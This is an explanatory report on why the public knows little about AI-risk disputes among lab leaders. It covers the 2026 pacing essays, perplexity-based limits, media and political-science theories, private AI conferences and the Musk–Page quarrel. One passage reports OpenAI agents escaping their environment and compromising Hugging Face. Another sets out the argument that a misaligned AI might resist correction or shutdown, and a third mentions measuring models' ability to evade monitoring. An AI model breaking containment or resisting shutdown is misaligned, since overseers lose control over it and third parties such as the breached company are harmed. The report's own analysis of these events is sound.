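# Public awareness of AI risk debates and how media bring technology leaders' disputes to light

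## The argument over AI risk and who has taken part in it

For more than a decade, a small number of technology founders, executives and researchers have argued about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. They did much of this in private, and the public learned of it late and in pieces. By the end of 2026, the heads of some of the largest AI companies were carrying on part of the dispute in public essays.

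In this debate, existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This includes a future in which people survive but can never again change course. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google DeepMind (Gemini).

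Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) summarizes the worry that AI will reach human or superhuman ability in all areas, then escape human control and do potentially catastrophic harm. A person can believe that AI will become this capable without believing that it will escape control and do such harm.

### What the disputants disagree about

The argument that people could lose control of AI starts from how engineers make these systems. They adjust billions of numerical settings until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule, and the result may pursue aims that nobody intended. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of preventing this. If a badly aligned system were also far more capable than its overseers, it might resist correction, since being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any aim it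 had.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks the size of the risks depends on how carefully people build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that with the right choices, "we can make them very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that careful operation will be enough for superintelligence.

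In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) links this to a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. The break-in is good evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence for the full scenario, which requires a system that people cannot bring back under control.

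People in the industry have disagreed about whether it would be bad for machines to replace humans, a question most people would find odd. Elon Musk says he fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over it. Executives who speak in public now mostly say it would be bad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times in November 2026 that he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". The two differ on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

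The more practical dispute has been over who should build the technology. According to Axios, OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they trusted that structure more than the for-profit one at Google, then the leading lab. Amodei's reason for building AI is that authoritarian states must not get there first. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reports Altman's warning in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave nobody else a say. Musk, Altman and Amodei each concluded that a careful developer should lead, and each then helped found a company to do so.

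The remaining dispute is over how fast to develop AI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping would be risky as well as hard, because costs fall every year, the number of builders keeps growing, and enforcement would take something like a global surveillance regime. Amodei also calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants to slow down. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project want to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown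 in the United States alone would end before the work was finished.

### The participants

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the best-known academic book on AI risk, *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher in California, had been making a starker case since the 2000s. He holds that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and he wants governments to halt the work. Neither man ran a company that trained frontier models, but several people who later ran such companies had read their work.

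Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google, with Page as its chief executive, bought it in 2014. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had invested in DeepMind and disliked Google's ownership of it. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others. He left its board in 2018, started a competitor called xAI in 2023 and later sued OpenAI. Amodei led research at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic in 2021. The members of this small group were colleagues or investors in one another's ventures before they became rivals.

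Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio turned his research towards safety. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

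Other researchers reject the terms of the debate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, have argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, the exploitation of low-paid workers who label data, and the concentration of power in a few firms. Some critics add that AI companies benefit from such talk because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) complained that warning the public gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the company it is meant to restrain). A person can logically worry about present harms and extinction at once. The critics claim that one worry draws attention away from the other, and researchers can test that.

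### The exchange on pacing, November and December 2026

Amodei argued in his first essay, published in September 2026, that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman responded that month by backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. He insisted, however, that pacing does not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

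On 30 November Amodei published the sequel, an outline for American legislation built on five elements:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors without human direction
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

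He also described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted it. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

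Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it.

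A limit needs a ruler, and Altman and Brockman backed one that Pachocki had put forward a week or so earlier. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of N words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words), note the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p, and perplexity = e^loss

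If the model gave every correct word a probability of one tenth, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and admitted that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he says this.

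Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but found three faults with loss as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 had reported them by the next morning in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss misses what models learn after pretraining, in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards them for solving problems. Kaplan gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A cap on loss would therefore have applied to the weaker model first. The second is that a lab could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. The third is that a cap would push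 labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour people did not intend. He would keep loss as one measure and add others: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov, an outsider, had already estimated the size of the first fault. Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and estimated that, at a constant perplexity, their capability still rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carries over to the leading labs, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

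People outside the labs could follow this exchange closely, and a few could contribute to it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the delay to a general audience. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, dismissed OpenAI's proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

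But nobody at OpenAI had to answer Downes or Ivanov. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to labs that broke it. In 2023, they and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had said that people should set the limits of such systems democratically, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Readers had no formal part in the exchange, though American voters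 have an indirect say in Amodei's five elements, which would go through Congress.

### Awareness, concern and participation

Awareness, concern and participation are easy to confuse. Awareness is knowing that the debate over AI risk exists, and concern is being worried about AI. Participation is taking part in a process through which ordinary people can affect a decision, not just hearing about the decision or answering a poll on it.

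Any of them can occur without the others. Someone who read about Anthropic's delay is aware of the debate but may not be worried, while someone who has never heard of Amodei may still tell a pollster that AI could end humanity if the question mentions the idea. It therefore matters whether a survey measures unprompted awareness (the share of people who name AI themselves when asked what could end humanity) or prompted concern (the share who say they are worried when asked about the danger directly). A high figure for prompted concern is poor evidence that people know what the labs are arguing about, and being worried does not give people a say in the argument.

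The evidence comes in several kinds, which answer different questions. Political scientists and media researchers have theories about why some issues never reach the public, which a single case can illustrate but hardly prove. Court records and memoirs establish who wrote what to whom in the few episodes that ended up in a courtroom or a book, but give little indication of how many people ever heard of them. Close reading of books, podcasts and films shows what audiences could have learned, but not whether they did. Content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts for their topics, tone or the people they quote, extends this to thousands of news stories with the same limitation. Surveys measure what people know and fear, though the wording of a question can change the answers considerably and a single poll cannot show what caused them. Experiments can identify causes by showing different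 material to randomly chosen groups, but the exposure is usually brief and the follow-up questions come soon after. Trials of public participation, such as citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot study an issue and make recommendations, show what people conclude when they have time and balanced information. Researchers have to check later whether anyone with power acted on the recommendations.

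## Why a few leaders argue and the public is absent: explanations from political and media research

Between 1957 and 1990, political scientists, sociologists and media researchers developed five theories that, though not about AI, could explain why a few leaders argue about it while most of the public is absent. Some of these scholars looked for the cause in the behaviour of powerful people, others in the ordinary habits of voters or reporters. More than one theory may be right, but they lead to different expectations about AI, so this section discusses them separately.

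### Non-decisions

Political scientists of the 1950s often studied power by recording who won public disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this misses the disputes that never happen. If a group can ensure that only harmless questions come up, nobody sees it win. A choice that those with power keep off the public agenda in this way is called a non-decision.

This can happen without a conspiracy. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, though nobody has threatened him. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to be alone, or assume that his colleagues would shelve whatever he proposed.

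An early episode in AI looks similar. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board one of the conditions of the sale. Google never told the public who sat on the board, and no legislature debated who should oversee such a company. If Bachrach and Baratz's account holds for AI, the questions that most threaten the labs (whether anyone should build superintelligence, and who should own it) will get less public debate than less threatening ones, such as how to test a model before release.

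It is hard to show that a non-decision happened, since many questions are off the agenda at any moment, mostly because nobody cares about them. Matthew Crenson found a way around this in 1971 by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not do so until 1962. Researchers have no similar pair of cases to compare for AI.

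Any explanation that relies on secrecy alone also fits the public record poorly. Musk told his Twitter followers in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and two months later he compared building it to summoning a demon. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full AI could end the human race. People trying to keep a subject off the agenda do not issue public warnings about it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier labs, which several AI companies openly opposed and the governor vetoed, so this was an ordinary political decision with a visible winner. The theory is most plausible in a narrower form, in which leaders publicised the danger but kept to themselves the choice of who would build the technology and on what terms.

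### Rational ignorance

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, explained public ignorance without supposing that anybody hides anything. Information takes time to absorb even when it costs no money, so a rational person gathers it only while it is worth more than the time. For a voter, the value of studying an issue is the gain from the right side winning, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election. Studying pays if

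p × B > h × w

where p is the chance that this one vote is decisive, B is what the better result is worth to the voter, h is the number of hours needed and w is the value of an hour.

If an American needs 20 hours to learn the basics of the AI dispute and values an hour at $20, learning them costs $400. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, which can serve as p. If one candidate's AI policy would lower this voter's own risk of death by one percentage point, and a whole life is valued at $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume when they weigh safety rules, then B is $100,000 and p × B is about a sixth of a cent. The right result would have to be worth $24 billion to this voter to justify spending the 20 hours. Even if the wrong winner meant the voter's certain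 death, the expected return would be only 17 cents. These figures generously assume that studying is certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one.

Downs concluded that political ignorance is a rational response to life in a large democracy, not a sign of apathy. He added in a book published the same year (quoted by the economics blogger DBx, 2017) that voters benefit from a well-informed electorate whether or not they are informed themselves. Everyone therefore has a reason to let others do the work of becoming informed.

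Downs allowed for exceptions. Some people enjoy being informed, and some expect a very close election. Others, including most of the people who argue about AI, need information because they want to sway other people's votes or lobby the government. Altman's chance of affecting what happens is far greater than one in 60 million, and knowing the subject is his job. Downs also saw that when voters are unsure, anyone who can pay to supply them with facts can choose which facts to supply. A government that wants to be re-elected has to give these persuaders extra weight. Because information is costly and wealth is unequal, some people therefore have more influence than others, even if everyone is honest.

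On this view, most people will learn about AI only from what Downs called the "free" stream of information, such as small talk with friends or the car radio, or from entertainment. A film could teach them more than a policy paper. They should also learn much faster if their own opinion gains influence, as it does for the few dozen members of a citizens' assembly.

But the sum above counts only the voter's own benefit, a serious omission when the danger is to everybody. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting can be rational for people who care even slightly about others, because in a bigger electorate each vote is less likely to matter but benefits more people if it does. Suppose all 340 million Americans get the same reduction in risk, and the voter cares about each of them a thousandth as much as about himself. B becomes about $34 billion and p × B about $567, so the $400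 of study is worth it. If studying has only a one-in-ten chance of correcting the vote, the return drops to $57 and ignorance is rational again. For existential risk, Downs's conclusion therefore depends on guesses about how altruistic people are and how much 20 hours of reading would change their votes.

Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, a large number of barely informed voters will still choose what most of them would want if they were well informed, because their mistakes cancel out. This would not help much if the candidates did not differ on AI, or if the voters had all heard the same slanted facts from the same persuaders.

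### Agenda-setting

Much of the free information people receive comes from news organisations. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested whether the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's political news.

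The more emphasis the most prominent items gave a main issue, the more important voters tended to consider it, with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters noticed only news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than news about their own side.

Agenda-setting concerns which issues people think are important, not what they conclude about them. If it works for AI as it seemed to in Chapel Hill, people will call AI an important problem when coverage is heavy and forget it when coverage falls, regardless of what happens inside the labs. They might still learn little about the risk. McCombs and Shaw found that much of the 1968 campaign coverage analysed who was winning rather than the issues, and reporters can easily cover AI the same way, as a race between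 companies.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlation did not prove the effect. Editors may have been following their readers' worries, or both may have been following events, such as the Vietnam War. Their sample was also small and came from one town, and they had only a handful of issues to correlate. Ten years later, in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder wrote that the follow-up research had caused considerable confusion, with scholars divided even over which way the influence ran. In experiments, they found that people who watched newscasts with extra stories about a problem tended to rate it as more important, which is much better evidence of cause. The nine news sources in the Chapel Hill study carried largely the same news, however, and the experiments don't settle whether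 the effect is as strong now that two neighbours may get their AI news from different podcasts.

### Indexing

Agenda-setting research does not explain why editors pick the issues and voices they do. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed that reporters at the leading news organisations "index" the range of views in their stories to the range among officials who can affect the outcome. In his account, outsiders who share one side's opinion get a hearing while powerful people disagree, but lose it when the disagreement ends, even if the public still agrees with them.

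Bennett tested this on the New York Times between January 1983 and October 1986, when President Reagan wanted money for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Of 889 opinions on the policy in news reports, 604 came from within the American government. Only 139 came from other Americans, including 30 mentions of opinion polls. In mid-1986, after a fierce campaign that accused opponents of being soft on communism, the opposition in the House of Representatives collapsed. Opposing voices from outside government then almost disappeared from the Times, although most Americans were still against the policy. When Bennett had earlier challenged the television anchor Tom Brokaw over NBC's dropping of another Central American story, El Salvador, Brokaw asked him what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

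The people who can affect the outcome in AI are mostly executives, so Bennett's theory has to be extended from officials to executives. If that extension holds, coverage of AI risk should grow when lab leaders quarrel, and critics such as Gebru or Yudkowsky should get attention mainly when someone powerful is taking a similar position. Bennett observed that voices outside the range of official debate usually reach the news through protests or lawbreaking, and that the coverage is then unflattering. He also expected the range to be narrower in foreign affairs than in household economics, so stories about an AI race with China should quote a narrower range of sources than stories about AI and jobs.

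Yudkowsky looks like a counterexample to indexing. In March 2023 *Time* published his essay calling for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI training, which no leading lab or major government supported. A defender of indexing can reply that prominent people were already divided, since Musk and many well-known researchers had signed an open letter a week earlier asking for a six-month pause. That reply is reasonable, but if anyone famous enough to sign an open letter counts as powerful, almost no story could contradict the theory. Researchers testing the theory on AI have to decide beforehand whose disagreements count.

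### Competition for attention

AI also has to compete with every other problem for public attention. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that this attention is scarce, and that problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the media and legislatures, each with a limited "carrying capacity". Ray Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008) gives the examples of a newspaper, which has only so many columns, and a congressional committee, which can hold only so many hearings. Success in one arena helps a problem enter the next, since a hearing gives reporters something to cover. But a problem needs fresh drama to stay there. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, Frank Geels and Caetano Penna summarise the result as a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number are kept alive by professionals and activists, and most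 remain on the margins.

Global warming is an encouraging precedent for people trying to publicize a neglected danger. Scientists' warnings about it attracted little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of summer 1988. In the 2000s, AI risk was mostly the concern of a small community of writers and researchers. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the OpenAI board's sudden firing of Altman a year later, and the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 may have played the same role for AI risk as that summer did for global warming. If so, public attention will come in bursts, and quarrels between famous men will reach more people than arguments about alignment. What people mean by "the AI problem" would also change from year to year, for example from extinction to unemployment.

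Hilgartner and Bosk's account can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because whichever subject fills the front pages can be said to have had the most drama. Few subjects are more dramatic than the end of humanity, yet for years it got very little space. The account also predates the web. Blogs and podcasts have since added a great deal of room for coverage, but the time people have for reading and listening has not grown to match, so subjects probably now compete for that time rather than for space in newspapers.

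### Ownership, secrecy and rivalry

Some causes are more specific to AI, most obviously private ownership. A company does not have to hold a public hearing before it trains a model. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI firms now write rules that affect the public much as laws do, "without the ordinary pathways of public authorization". An appeals process or a court-like board may make a company's decisions fairer, but it does not explain why the company should be making them. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation up to citizen control. They place users of AI no higher than the rungs for informing and consultation.

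Private ownership of AI companies explains why the public takes little part in their disputes much better than it explains why the public knows little about them. Banks and carmakers are private too, and people hear plenty about their disputes. Voters also have some influence over private companies, because their elected representatives can regulate these companies.

Confidentiality agreements affect awareness more directly. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to found the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. Employees who signed and kept quiet were close to Bachrach and Baratz's silent professor, but with money at stake. The story caused a scandal within days. Altman apologised, OpenAI dropped the terms,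 and a group of current and former lab employees published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. Agreements like these can delay what outsiders learn, perhaps by years, but they can't explain silence among chief executives, who are free to speak.

Commercial rivalry can both keep information secret and bring it to light. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training data, citing competition as well as safety. But Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in answer to OpenAI's, and Musk's lawsuit put private emails into the court record. Rivalry between countries seems more likely to narrow the debate, because it gives governments their own reason to accept secrecy and moves AI towards foreign policy, where Bennett expected fewer voices.

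The difficulty of the subject also raises h in Downs's calculation. Abiri separates the opacity that comes from trade secrets from the opacity that comes from complexity, and publishing everything would remove only the first. Still, people do not need to master a technology to have a view on it. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand nuclear disarmament, and presumably few of them knew much physics. People can likewise have a view on whether anyone should build superintelligence without technical knowledge, though they would need it to judge whether perplexity is a good measure to use in limiting it.

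### Three meetings by invitation

Several of these causes operate at once in private conferences. AI researchers had a famous model for such meetings in the Asilomar conference of February 1975. In the early 1970s molecular biologists had learned to splice DNA from different organisms and worried that they might create new diseases. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford publicly called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and researchers in the field then met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how to resume them.

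According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg chose the guests. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, counts 153 participants, all scientists except for 16 journalists and four lawyers. The journalists could watch and record the sessions if they filed no stories until the conference ended. On the third day, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which insisted that the public take part in decisions about this research. They did not formally discuss it. That evening the lawyers told them that the public would demand a say anyway. The next morning the participants approved the organisers' statement, with four or five voting against it. A day later, a federal advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for government-funded laboratories. Berg, Baltimore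 and colleagues published the final version, *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), in *Science* that June.

Forty years later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers admitted no media and barred people from sharing each other's talks or statements without permission, so that everyone would speak candidly. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* reports that the organisers did not make the meeting public until it was over, and names Musk and all three founders of DeepMind among those present. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the meeting, which *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*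 (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) called a "private conference". Afterwards the institute published an open letter, a list of research priorities and the names of the participants, and most speakers posted their talks.

The institute's next large meeting, in January 2017, was at Asilomar itself, again by invitation. It is less clear whether reporters attended. The institute released recordings, including a panel on superintelligence with Musk, Hassabis and Bostrom, and a list of 23 principles for AI. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it. This was a sensible way to find common ground, but it also excluded whatever the participants most disagreed about.

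Reporters could describe the argument itself at the 1975 Asilomar meeting, while in 2015 the public received mainly the results. This comparison does not quite show that closed doors kept people out of the AI debate. The 2015 meeting increased publicity, because within two weeks Musk publicly gave $10 million for AI safety research. Ordinary people also had no more part in the 1975 meeting than in the 2015 one. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that people often hold up the 1975 meeting as an example of science regulating itself, but Fredrickson describes years of town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress afterward, with open conflict in places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ann Arbor, Michigan.

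Residents of those towns could object to laboratories nearby, and the biologists depended on public money. Daniel Singer, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, had told them that the public would want a say because it was paying for the research. That argument did not apply to Google or OpenAI, whose research was privately funded. Following the 1975 statement became a condition of federal support, but the 2015 letter and the 2017 principles were not binding. This suggests that private ownership of AI research did more to keep the public out than the meetings' guest lists did.

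### Predictions that later evidence can test

- If non-decisions matter, emails and court records will show leaders discussing who should own and control advanced AI while leaving those questions out of their public warnings.
- If ignorance is rational, most people will know little about the dispute even when coverage is plentiful, but those who receive time, information and a real say will learn quickly.
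- If the media set the agenda, the share of people who name AI unprompted as a major danger will rise after coverage rises, and not before it.
- If reporters index their stories to elites, they will quote executives and officials far more than the public, and will quote outside critics mostly while powerful people are divided.
- If problems compete for scarce attention, interest in AI risk will jump after dramatic events and fall back even when the danger has not changed.
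- If private ownership is the main barrier, awareness and concern can both grow a great deal without giving the public any more part in the labs' decisions.

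## Case histories: the Musk–Page quarrel and the OpenAI court records

Two private disputes have become public in enough detail to compare with those predictions. The first is an argument about AI that Elon Musk and Larry Page had in front of other guests at a party. It reached a wide audience only in 2023. The second is the negotiation among OpenAI's founders over who would control the lab. Much of it took place by email, and it became public because Musk sued his former partners.

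### Five tellings of one quarrel

The first printed account of the quarrel is by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organiser of the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party he attended in Napa Valley, California, given by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. After dinner and cocktails, Page and Musk debated the future of AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened and joined in.

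In this account, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He argued that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

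Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against other species, and the usual argument against that prejudice is that animals can suffer. Page's use of the word needs a similar premise, that digital minds would have experiences of some kind, since otherwise there would be nobody to be prejudiced against. Yet when he and Tegmark discussed over dinner that evening whether machines would necessarily be conscious, Page called the issue a red herring. One clause in someone else's book is too little to judge his reasoning by, but none of the five accounts gives more.

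Tegmark was not neutral, because Musk had given his institute money that January and he shared Musk's view that AI needed safety research. He still wrote warmly about Page, calling him passionate and eloquent. His account of the night does not mention a broken friendship or the founding of OpenAI.

Musk told the story himself to Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023. He said that he and Page used to be close friends, that they would talk about AI safety when he stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and that these talks led him to co-found OpenAI. According to Futurism (2023), he claimed that Page wanted "basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible", and that Page called him a speciesist when he asked how they would make sure humanity was okay. Musk mentioned witnesses but did not name them, and he did not say the insult happened at a party. In the same interview he promoted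 TruthGPT, a chatbot he was building to compete with OpenAI's, so he had a commercial reason to present himself as the founder who had cared about safety from the start.

The third version appeared in September 2023 in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, for which Musk was a main source. Isaacson placed the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party and included dialogue. As Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises the scene, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, and Page called him a "specist". Musk replied that he was pro-human. Isaacson also reported that Musk tried to arrange financing to stop Google from buying DeepMind and told Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

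Isaacson also offered a different reason for the end of the friendship. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, reports that OpenAI hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, and quotes Musk saying that Page felt betrayed and "refused to hang out with me anymore". In this account, Page ended the friendship over a hiring dispute, not over Musk's beliefs about humanity's future. Thier's article also shows how easily a retelling changes a story. A word inserted into its quotation from the Fox interview has Page hoping to "[become]" a digital god, whereas Musk had accused him of wanting to build one.

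In December 2023 the New York Times published the fourth version, and the first by reporters. For *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, two of whom had been at the party. The article dates the party to July 2015 and describes more than 30 guests, a fire pit beside a swimming pool, and Page speaking in a whisper because of a long-standing problem with his vocal cords. He predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Many of the guests seemed amused and took the argument for another of the esoteric debates common at Silicon Valley parties. Musk later called the insult "the last straw", and the two men stopped speaking soon after the party.

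The article came out about two weeks after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Sam Altman, when editors had reason to want a history of the feuds behind AI. It began that history with the eight-year-old argument.

Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He dated the conversation to 2015 and told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He spoke in a monotone for most of the day and was most animated when he recounted his talks with Page, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) was already calling the anecdote "oft-told". Because Musk could be charged with perjury if he lied, his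 testimony is somewhat better evidence than a television interview. But it was still only his own account, which he had been giving for three years and which now supported his legal claim that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to protect humanity.

### The date, and Page's silence

IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* notes that Isaacson and the Times give different years for the quarrel. If it happened in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, it could be the reason Musk tried to prevent the sale. An argument in July 2015, a year and a half after the sale, could only help to explain the founding of OpenAI.

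The evidence for 2015 is better. Tegmark was there, named the exact day, and published his account two years later. The Times had two guests among its sources, and Musk gave the year as 2015 in court. Musk and Page may have had much the same argument at both parties, since Musk told CNBC in 2023 that he constantly urged Page to be careful.

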